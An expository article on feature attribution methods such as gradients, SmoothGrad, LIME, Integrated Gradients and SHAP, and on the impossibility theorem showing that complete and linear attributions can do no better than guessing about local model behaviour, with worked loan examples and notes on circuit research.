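# Impossibility theorems and disagreement between methods in feature attribution, and what they mean for circuit research

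## Feature attribution methods and the properties claimed for them

Feature attribution methods give each input of a machine-learning model a number meant to measure how much that input mattered for one output. The inputs, or features, may be the entries on a form, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Practitioners use these methods on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees.

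Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability that a loan applicant will repay. It outputs 0.35 for one applicant, and the bank refuses the loan. The loan officer may want to know which entries on the form mattered most. The applicant wants to know what to change and in which direction, such as whether a higher credit score would help, or whether closing an old account would help or hurt. Researchers call this task recourse. The bank's auditor worries that the model may be using a spurious feature, meaning one that it should ignore, such as the postcode. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call such concrete questions end-tasks, and their example of a spurious feature is a watermark on an X-ray used to predict disease. The applicant and the auditor are both asking about counterfactual model behaviour, which is what the model would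 output if a feature took a different value within some stated range. The loan officer's question is vaguer, because "mattered" has no definite meaning until someone decides what to compare the application with.

Attributions sometimes help with questions of this kind. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which patches of each image counted towards the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The result shows why people wanted such tools, although the sample was small and the same students answered both times, without a comparison group.

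### Methods that look only near the input

Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ for the input and $\phi_j$ for the attribution of feature $j$. The simplest method takes the gradient:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ moves very slightly and the other features stay put.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output, a well-known weakness called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the one-feature model $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, although setting the feature to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

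Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_j = x_j \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

Gradient times input estimates how much of the output would disappear if feature $j$ were zero, assuming the output changes linearly. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the method this way. Multiplying by the input does not fix saturation, because the product is still zero when the gradient is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that it also has a side effect on images. If black is encoded as 0, black pixels always get zero attribution, so a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, even when the model recognises it correctly.

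SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_i)}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because an image classifier's partial derivatives can differ sharply between pictures that look identical to a person, so the gradient at any single point means little. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and that using more than about 50 copies changed little. They judged clarity by eye, since nobody had a true attribution to compare the maps with.

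LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model to the outputs of $f$ around $x$ and reports its coefficients. For numerical features Bilodeau and colleagues write it as

$$\phi = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(\beta \cdot x' - f(x'))^2\big] + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where $x'$ ranges over random points near $x$ and the last term discourages large coefficients. The result is the straight-line rule that best imitates the model in that neighbourhood. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works where gradients do not exist. In the original version Ribeiro and colleagues delete words from a text or grey out patches of an image, and give more weight to the altered copies that stay closest to the original. "Near" is a looser notion there than it is for a gradient: some of the copies have lost most of their words.

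### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame, which is to imagine the cause absent and compare the outcomes. A model usually has no setting for "absent", so the user has to supply a baseline, which is a reference input, or a distribution of inputs, against which the method computes the attribution. They suggest a black image for image classifiers, and a vector of zeros in place of the word representations for text models. The bank might choose an applicant with average entries, or use all its past applicants as the distribution.

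Occlusion is the most direct comparison. It replaces one feature with its baseline value $b_j$, often zero, and records the change in output:

$$\phi_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced by } b_j)$$

With a baseline of zero, gradient times input is the linear estimate of this quantity. It falls between the two families because it compares the input with zero but evaluates the model only at $x$.

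Integrated Gradients (IG), introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, moves all the features together. For a baseline $b$ it is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha (x - b))}{\partial x_j} \, d\alpha$$

IG averages the slope for feature $j$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the change in that feature. In the saturated model above, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the feature changes by 2, so IG gives 1, which equals the change in output. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral. When the baseline is a distribution, one averages the result over examples drawn from it.

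SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In its marginal form, with a baseline distribution $\mu$, the attribution is

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!} \Big[ f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \Big]$$

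Here $S$ runs over every set of features without $j$. Features in $S$ take their values from $x$, and the rest take theirs from $X$. Equivalently, suppose we draw a past applicant at random, put the features in random order, and switch them one by one to the current applicant's values. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is the average change in output when feature $j$ switches. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for more than a handful of features, software estimates the sum from samples.

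Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in a conditional form, in which the missing features take values typical of examples that share the known feature values. To compute it, they assumed that features are independent, which produces the marginal form. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the most common implementation is also marginal. When features depend on each other, the marginal form may give the bank's model unrealistic inputs, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two forms use value functions that agree only when the features are mutually independent.

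### Completeness and linearity

IG and SHAP share two properties, completeness and linearity. The plain gradient is linear as well, but none of the purely local methods is complete. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

If past applicants average 0.60 and the refused applicant gets 0.35, the attributions must add up to −0.25. Occlusion does not guarantee this. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature 1, and the two attributions sum to twice the actual change in output.

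Bilodeau and colleagues call an attribution method linear if, for any model without feature interactions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, feature $j$ gets the attribution it would receive if $f_j$ were the entire model. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for a broader property. They require the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues need only the narrower property, which follows from the broader one if the method also gives zero to any feature on which a function does not depend. The other terms of the sum then contribute nothing to the attribution of feature $j$.

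Taken together, completeness and linearity leave no freedom at all on a model without interactions. A one-feature model has only one attribution, and completeness sets it equal to the change in output. So every complete and linear method must return

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X_j \sim \mu_j} f_j(X_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the distribution of feature $j$ in the baseline.

Researchers came to treat such properties as guarantees partly because attributions are hard to test. One popular test is to remove the pixels with the highest attributions and check whether the model's score falls. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall only because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. They found no empirical test that could distinguish the attribution method's errors from the model's, so they listed properties that any acceptable method should have and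 looked for a method that has them.

They describe completeness as a sanity check that the method accounts reasonably fully for the model's output, which is clearly desirable when the output's numeric value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. Completeness also rules out the saturation failure, because if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature has to receive the whole difference in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) goes further and uses completeness to give meaning to an attribution's size and sign. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) illustrates linearity with several models that vote, where the attribution for the vote should be the weighted sum of the attributions for the individual models.

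Lundberg and Lee then proved a uniqueness theorem for methods that explain an output as a sum of one term per feature. Only the Shapley value satisfies completeness (which they call local accuracy), gives zero attribution to missing features, and is consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) accordingly presents SHAP as a "strict theoretical improvement" over the earlier method for decision trees. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that among methods that integrate the gradient along a single path from baseline to input, only IG always treats interchangeable features alike.

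The two theorems single out different methods, so they cannot both have identified the correct attribution. Each depends on a choice that the theorem does not determine. Lundberg and Lee's requires deciding what the model outputs when features are missing, and the result for IG compares only methods that follow a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averaging over several paths yields other methods that satisfy all their axioms, including the Shapley value. They also claimed that IG satisfies completeness for any function differentiable almost everywhere. That condition is too weak, because the gradient may not exist anywhere on the straight path IG uses, as with $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Bilodeau and colleagues state the property with stronger conditions that exclude such cases.

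A more basic limit is that completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. It fixes the total of −0.25 for the refused applicant but does not determine how the output would change if her credit score rose by twenty points. Users still read the individual attributions as answers to such questions, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich enough models, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at answering them.

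### A linear model and a non-linear one

For $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, the gradient, IG and SHAP all give $(3,2)$. The gradient is the same everywhere, so IG multiplies it by each feature's change from the baseline, which is 1. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. Switching $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 3 if it goes first and from 2 to 5 if it goes second, an increase of 3 either way. Switching $x_2$ likewise adds 2 in either order. The attributions sum to 5, as completeness requires.

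The methods would also agree with weights other than 3 and 2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that on linear models, gradient times input and occlusion with zero both return each weight times its feature, as do DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation when their baseline is zero. The plain gradient matches them here only because both features equal 1. At $(2,1)$ it still gives $(3,2)$, while the others give $(6,2)$.

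| Method | $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(2,1)$ | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2) | (6, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (3, 2) | (6, 2) | (1, 1) |
| IG | (3, 2) | (6, 2) | (1, 0) |
| SHAP | (3, 2) | (6, 2) | (½, ½) |
| Change in output from $(0,0)$ | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The linear case also shows how a baseline affects the interpretation of an attribution. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. An applicant whose income is exactly average gets an attribution of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it. When a feature differs from its average, dividing the attribution by that difference recovers the weight, so the attribution still contains the information that the applicant and the auditor need. This division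 does not generally work when the model's slope varies across inputs.

The last column of the table comes from an example in Sundararajan and colleagues' own work, in which a bank lends the smaller of two limits: 1, set by income, and 3, set by collateral. Along the straight path from zero, the income limit is always the smaller, so IG assigns it all the credit. SHAP splits the credit because raising either limit alone from zero leaves the loan at zero. Both attributions sum to 1, and both methods are complete and linear. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". IG's answer is more useful here to an applicant who wants to borrow slightly more, since only a higher income limit would help her, but that depends on her question and this function and does not follow from completeness or linearity.

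In these formulas, $x$ does not have to be the input of the whole model. A neural network computes its output through layers of intermediate values called activations, and one can treat the activations at any layer as $x$ and everything downstream as $f$. The baseline can then be the activations that another input produces. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* extends IG to internal neurons. Circuit research, which looks for the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task, uses similar arithmetic. For example, attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations to estimate the effect of swapping one for the other. Proofs and experiments about input features are therefore relevant to circuits too, to the extent that their assumptions also hold for activations.

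## Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing

Suppose a loan applicant learns that her number of open accounts has a large positive attribution. She can't safely infer that closing one would lower her score if the attribution comes from a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or IG, and the model could be any member of a moderately rich class. Bilodeau and colleagues published a proof that such inferences are unsafe in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. Closing an account would raise her score under some models in the class and lower it under others, yet the number of accounts can have exactly the same attribution in both kinds of model.

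### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues make the applicant's question precise by treating it as a hypothesis test. Take one feature $j$ and a radius $\delta > 0$, and write $I = [x_j - \delta,\ x_j + \delta]$ for the interval around the feature's current value. The user has two hypotheses, a null and an alternative, about how the output behaves as feature $j$ moves through $I$ while the other features stay fixed. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models that fit the null hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set that fit the alternative. The applicant's null hypothesis might be that the output falls as the number of accounts grows, and her alternative that it rises. For an auditor worried about the postcode, the null hypothesis would be that the output is constant across $I$, and the alternative that it varies by some significant amount. None of these hypotheses restricts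 what the model does outside $I$.

A test is a function $h$ that takes the attributions and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, a number between 0 and 1. It may use the sign of $\phi_j$, compare $\phi_j$ with a threshold, rank the features, or feed all the attributions into a second neural network. The only restriction is that it has no other access to the model. Someone who forms an opinion from a bar chart of SHAP values is informally applying such a test.

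Two numbers measure how good a test is:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f))$$

Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. The infimum (in effect, the minimum) makes both of them worst cases over models. This standard is harsh, since a test that errs on a single strange model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ can have a specificity of 0. But it is the right standard for a guarantee, which has to hold for whichever model the user has, and researchers valued completeness and linearity as guarantees.

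A perfect test would have sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1. In the theorem, random guessing means ignoring the attributions and rejecting the null hypothesis with some fixed probability $q$, which gives sensitivity $q$ and specificity $1 - q$. By choosing $q$, the user can get any sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1 without computing an attribution.

### The assumptions and the result

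The first assumption concerns the baseline. Some of it has to lie outside the interval:

$$\mu_j(\mathbb{R} \setminus I) > 0$$

If the baseline consists of past applicants, some of them must have a number of accounts that differs from hers by more than $\delta$. A single reference input can also satisfy the assumption. For example, a black image satisfies it for every pixel brighter than $\delta$. The feature's average over the baseline must also be finite, because otherwise the average output in the definition of completeness may not exist.

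The second assumption is about the class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that it can represent piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined end to end. Neural networks with ReLU units can do this. The proof itself needs only one family of such functions. Let $g$ be some piecewise linear behaviour on $I$, and let $\beta$ be any slope. Define

$$f_{g,\beta}(t) = \begin{cases} g(x_j - \delta) & \text{if } t < x_j - \delta \\ g(t) & \text{if } t \in I \\ g(x_j + \delta) + \beta\,(t - x_j - \delta) & \text{if } t > x_j + \delta \end{cases}$$

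This function follows $g$ inside the interval, stays level to the left of it, and continues with slope $\beta$ to the right. For some behaviour $g_0$ that fits the null hypothesis and some $g_1$ that fits the alternative, the class has to contain the whole family:

$$f_{g_0,\beta} \in \mathcal{F}_0 \quad \text{and} \quad f_{g_1,\beta} \in \mathcal{F}_1 \quad \text{for every } \beta \in \mathbb{R}$$

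A bound proved with these simple functions also holds for every class that includes them, however complicated its other models are, because adding models can't improve the worst case.

Under these two assumptions, every complete and linear attribution method and every test $h$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

So no test that relies on such attributions can rise above the line that a coin already reaches.

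### The proof

If a model has only one feature, every complete method must give that feature the attribution $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$.

Now fix the behaviour $g$ near $x$ and compute the attribution for $f_{g,\beta}$. The slope $\beta$ affects only the part of the baseline that lies to the right of the interval, so

$$\phi(f_{g,\beta}) = A_g - \beta m, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - x - \delta,\ 0)\big]$$

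Here $A_g$ is the attribution when $\beta = 0$, and $m$ measures how far the baseline extends, on average, past the right end of the interval. If some of the baseline lies there, $m$ is positive. (If all of the outside mass lies to the left, one tilts the left-hand piece instead, and the argument is the same.) As $\beta$ runs through the real numbers, $A_g - \beta m$ therefore takes every real value. To obtain a desired attribution $a$, set

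$$\beta = \frac{A_g - a}{m}$$

The function on $I$ has not changed. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output on the baseline, and that average can take any value without the model changing near $x$.

Linearity extends this to many features. In a model without interactions, the formula above still applies to feature $j$, with $f_j = f_{g,\beta}$. If two models differ only in their $j$-th term, every other feature has the same attribution in both, so the user gains nothing by looking at the full list.

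For the last step, pick any number $a$. One choice of slope gives a model $f_0$ in $\mathcal{F}_0$ whose attribution for feature $j$ is $a$, and another gives a model $f_1$ in $\mathcal{F}_1$ whose attribution is also $a$. The test receives identical attributions in the two cases, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, $h(a)$. Since specificity and sensitivity are worst cases,

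$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - h(a) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sens} \le h(a)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$, which is the theorem.

The argument in fact gives slightly more. It works for every value of $a$, so one can use the largest value of $h$ in the first inequality and the smallest in the second:

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1 - \big(\sup_a h(a) - \inf_a h(a)\big)$$

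In the worst case, any test whose verdict depends on the attribution of feature $j$ performs worse than random guessing.

The proof relies mainly on completeness, and a related result suggests that giving up linearity alone would not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses the broader form of linearity from Sundararajan and colleagues, and shows that attributions for a model that uses only one feature do not depend on this property. If a method is complete relative to a reference input $x'$ and gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, then the feature that the model uses must receive $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$, and all the others must receive zero. Two such models are enough to repeat the last step of the proof, so a method could violate linearity and still be subject to the bound if it keeps these two properties. Taimeskhanov and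 Garreau consider the two properties too restrictive and build their own framework on linearity instead.

### Two opposite models with one attribution

A numerical example of the proof uses an input of $x = 0.1$, a radius of $\delta = 0.2$ and a baseline distributed uniformly over $[-1, 1]$. The interval is then $[-0.1, 0.3]$. For the applicant, the feature could be her number of open accounts, rescaled so that $-1$ is the fewest in the bank's records and $1$ is the most.

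The baseline has density $\tfrac12$, so

$$m = \frac12 \int_{0.3}^{1} (t - 0.3)\, dt = \frac12 \cdot \frac{0.7^2}{2} = 0.1225$$

Let the first model rise with slope 1 inside the interval, with an output of 0 at $x$. Its output is $-0.2$ everywhere to the left of the interval. If it also stayed level on the right, at 0.2, the average output on the baseline would be $0.45 \times (-0.2) + 0.35 \times 0.2 = -0.02$, because 45 per cent of the baseline lies to the left, 35 per cent lies to the right, and the part inside averages to zero. So $A_g = 0.02$, and with slope $\beta$ on the right the attribution is

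$$\phi = 0.02 - 0.1225\,\beta$$

A slope of $\beta = -8$ makes this exactly 1.

Inside the interval, the second model is the opposite of the first, with slope $-1$, and its output at $x$ is again 0. On the left, its output is constant at 0.2. The same calculation gives $\phi = -0.02 - 0.1225\,\beta$, which equals 1 when $\beta$ is about $-8.33$.

One can check both results directly. On the right, the first model's output drops from 0.2 to $-5.4$, with an average of $-2.6$. Its average over the whole baseline is $0.45 \times (-0.2) + 0.35 \times (-2.6) = -1$. The second model's output drops from $-0.2$ to about $-6.03$, with an average of about $-3.11$, and $0.45 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times (-3.11)$ is again $-1$ up to rounding. Both models output 0 at $x$, so both attributions are $0 - (-1) = 1$. Showing the applicant her own score and the average score in addition to the attribution would not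 help her, since these are the same in both models too. (Outputs of this size are not probabilities, but dividing them by 20 and adding 0.35 would make them so without affecting the argument.)

In both models, the applicant's accounts count in her favour in the sense that she scores better than the average over the baseline. That average is low because both models heavily penalise people with many accounts. Closing one account would lower her score under the first model and raise it under the second.

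Other attributions are just as easy to produce. The table gives the slope needed to the right of the interval for each of three behaviours inside it.

| Output inside $[-0.1, 0.3]$ | Slope for attribution −1 | Slope for attribution 0 | Slope for attribution 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises with slope 1 | 8.33 | 0.16 | −8.00 |
| Constant | 8.16 | 0 | −8.16 |
| Falls with slope −1 | 8.00 | −0.16 | −8.33 |

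Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the three models in each column have the same attribution despite behaving differently near $x$, and that the three in each row have different attributions despite being identical near $x$. The middle row matters to the auditor because a feature can have an attribution of 1 or −1 even when the model ignores small changes in it. The middle column shows the reverse error, where a feature has an attribution of zero although the model responds to it near $x$.

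The most natural rule is to conclude that the output rises with the feature whenever the attribution is positive. The table also shows that this rule can do worse than a fair coin, which has a sensitivity and specificity of one half. The rule's sensitivity is 0 because a rising model can have attribution −1, and its specificity is 0 because a falling model can have attribution 1.

The example needs a slope as steep as −8 only to reach an attribution as large as 1. For an attribution of zero, slopes of 0.16 and −0.16 are enough, and the two models are then each other's negatives. Suppose the class limited slopes outside the interval to between −1 and 1 and kept the left side level. Rising models could then have attributions from about −0.10 to 0.14, and falling ones from about −0.14 to 0.10. An attribution of 0.12 could come only from a rising model, so the attribution would sometimes be informative.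 The worst-case bound would still hold, because the last step of the proof needs only one attribution that both kinds of model can have.

Nor does the example require a large network. The first model is

$$f(t) = -0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(t + 0.1) - 9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.3)$$

which a network with two hidden units can compute, and the second model needs no more than that.

### What does not follow

The theorem is sometimes misreported as a proof that completeness and linearity contradict each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states twice that Bilodeau and colleagues prove the two properties "cannot coexist". SHAP and IG have both properties, so they can coexist. If they were incompatible, the theorem would apply to no methods and would give no reason to distrust SHAP. The word "complete" may have contributed to the confusion, since Caraker and colleagues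 use it in their own theorem for a ranking of features without ties. The error does not affect the proof of their theorem, which concerns a different conflict, between models that fit the data about equally well.

The theorem also does not imply that complete and linear attributions carry no information. In any model without interactions, the loan officer can correctly read from the sign of the attribution whether the applicant's number of accounts puts her above or below the average over past applicants. The theorem's hypotheses instead concern the model's behavior within $\delta$ of the current value. A user could recover even that from attributions for two inputs with the same baseline. The average cancels, and in a model without interactions the difference between the attributions of feature $j$ at the two inputs equals the change in output due to that feature. But completeness gives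 her only what she would have learned by running the model on both inputs.

The impossibility result does not apply to some models because the second assumption fails. If the user knows that the model is linear, its slope near $x$ cannot change without changing everywhere else. With $f(t) = wt + c$ and the same input and baseline as in the example, the attribution is $0.1w$. A positive attribution then means that the model is increasing, so the sign rule that failed above has a specificity and sensitivity of 1 (excluding $w = 0$, which fits neither hypothesis). The rule still fails if the input equals the baseline average, because the attribution is then zero for every slope.

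Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how far this exception extends to models that are only nearly linear. They consider twice-differentiable models on $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of features, and methods that are complete, linear in the broader sense, and give zero to features without effect. They also require that a small change in the model's outputs cannot change the attributions by more than a fixed multiple $L$ of that change. For any point $x_0$ in this region, such a method must return

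$$\phi = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $M$ is the largest size of the matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how sharply the model can bend. For a linear model $M = 0$, the remainder $r$ disappears, and dividing by $x - x'$ recovers the slopes. When $M$ is small, the division still gives roughly the right slopes. The models in the table bend abruptly at the ends of the interval, and rounding off the corners would still leave them with a large $M$ if the rounded stretch were short. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it offers little reassurance about images or long texts.

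The first assumption can also fail if the user places the whole baseline inside the interval. With a single reference value of 0 in the example, the attribution is $f(0.1) - f(0)$, which is 0.1 for the model that rises near $x$ and −0.1 for the one that falls, whatever they do beyond 0.3. A baseline this close to the input makes a complete attribution sensitive to the behaviour the applicant cares about, because the attribution now directly compares two nearby inputs. But the user loses the comparison with a typical applicant or a blank image, which is usually the reason for choosing a baseline.

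Bilodeau and colleagues leave out conditional SHAP, which needs separate treatment. Because it takes the dependence between features into account, it can credit a feature for being correlated with another. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and that the model is $f(x) = x_1$. Learning either feature reveals the output, so conditional SHAP gives each of them $\tfrac12(x_1 - \mathbb{E}X_1)$. Linearity in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense would require $x_2$ to get zero, because its own term in the sum is zero. The proof's step from one feature to many therefore fails for conditional SHAP. When the features are independent, though, the conditional and marginal forms coincide, and the proof applies to both. The exception is not a reason to prefer conditional SHAP, because in this example it gives half of the credit to a feature that the model ignores, which is the error the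 auditor hopes to avoid.

Methods that are not complete also fall outside the theorem. The gradient at $x = 0.1$ is 1 for the first model in the example and −1 for the second, so it distinguishes them. This works because both models are linear throughout the interval, and saturation close to $x$ would still make it fail. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) gives a more general result of this kind. It counts an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that remain plausible. By that measure, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree.

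The theorem still applies if the attributions are processed afterwards. Ranking SHAP values or subtracting their mean gives a result that is no longer complete, but the ranking or subtraction counts as part of the test $h$. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns an order of importance among the internal components of a language model. The paper correctly states the theorem as a limit on what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model's local counterfactual behaviour, and gives two reasons for thinking its own method exempt. One is that the method yields an ordering, which stays the same if a constant is added to every score. That is not enough by itself, because the same is true of a ranking of SHAP values. The other reason, which the paper considers more substantive, is better. The method trains its scores to minimise a loss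 that the user has chosen for the task, so the scores need not be a function of any complete and linear attribution. The proof therefore does not cover the method, although only experiments can show whether its scores answer the user's question.

The bound describes the worst case, not how often attributions mislead in practice. The class contains pairs of opposite models with the same attribution, but training might seldom produce such models. Although the worst case would still be no better than guessing, someone who knew which models training tends to produce could do better on average. The proof doesn't show how much better, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and IG on networks trained on real data.

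## What the theorem means for practical questions

The applicant who wants a higher score and the auditor who suspects that the model uses the postcode are both asking how the model behaves within a stated range of the current input. Both questions can be framed as the theorem's hypothesis test, and Bilodeau and colleagues derive a corollary for each.

### Recourse and spurious features

For recourse on feature $j$, the two hypotheses are

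$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{f : f \text{ falls as } x_j \text{ rises through } I\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_1 = \{f : f \text{ rises as } x_j \text{ rises through } I\}$$

Neither set restricts the model outside $I$, so the proof applies. No rule that turns SHAP or IG values into advice can have a sensitivity and specificity that sum to more than 1.

Ranking features by their attributions is no more reliable than reading the signs. Take a model $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ in which raising $x_1$ slightly would hurt the applicant and raising $x_2$ slightly would help her. Changing the slopes outside the two intervals can give feature 1 an attribution of 2 and feature 2 an attribution of 1, or the reverse, without altering the effect of any change she could make. Attributions are also unreliable for telling an applicant whether some reachable value would raise her score from 0.35 to an approval threshold of 0.5,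 since that too depends only on the model's behavior inside $I$.

For a spurious feature, write $x_{j \to t}$ for the input with feature $j$ set to $t$. The hypotheses are

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \Big\{f : \sup_{t \in I} |f(x_{j \to t}) - f(x)| = 0\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_1 = \Big\{f : \sup_{t \in I} |f(x_{j \to t}) - f(x)| \ge \varepsilon\Big\}$$

(The published definition requires an output of zero, but it should require a change of zero.) For an auditor who relies on SHAP, clearing a model that responds to the feature is probably a worse mistake than accusing one that ignores it, because clearing the model ends the investigation.

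A watermark on an X-ray covers many pixels, but adding up their attributions doesn't help the auditor in the worst case. The model may respond to only one pixel of the watermark, and the slope outside that pixel's interval can still give the sum any value.

She can avoid the problem by choosing a different baseline. Suppose she wants to know what the output would be without the watermark, and she uses the same X-ray with the watermark removed as the baseline. SHAP and IG both assign zero to every pixel that is identical in the two images, so by completeness the attributions of the watermark pixels sum to the change in output, even if the pixels interact. But she could get the same total without either method by running the model on both images and subtracting the outputs.

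### Why the gradient can answer questions about small changes

The gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds where complete and linear methods fail, provided the range is small enough. Suppose the slope at $x$ is $s \neq 0$ and the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. At a distance $r$ from $x$ the slope can have changed by at most $Mr$, so it keeps its sign as long as

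$$r < \frac{|s|}{M}$$

With a slope of 0.5 and $M = 5$, the sign of the gradient is right for every change smaller than 0.1.

Making the range smaller does not help SHAP or IG. In the example with $x = 0.1$ and a baseline spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$, cutting $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.01 leaves 99 per cent of the baseline outside the interval. The model's behaviour inside the interval then affects the attribution even less, and for every $\delta$ there is a rising model and a falling one with the same attribution.

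Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness itself causes this conflict. An auditor would like a method to give zero to any feature that has no effect within $\delta$ of the input. If a model is flat in every feature within that range but has a different output at the baseline, the auditor's rule gives every feature zero. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the two outputs, which is not zero, so no method can satisfy both.

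Whether a zero gradient at a saturated point is misleading depends on the size of the change a user has in mind. At $x = 2$, the zero gradient of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ gives the exact effect of any change smaller than 1, but it misleads a user who wants to set the feature to 0.

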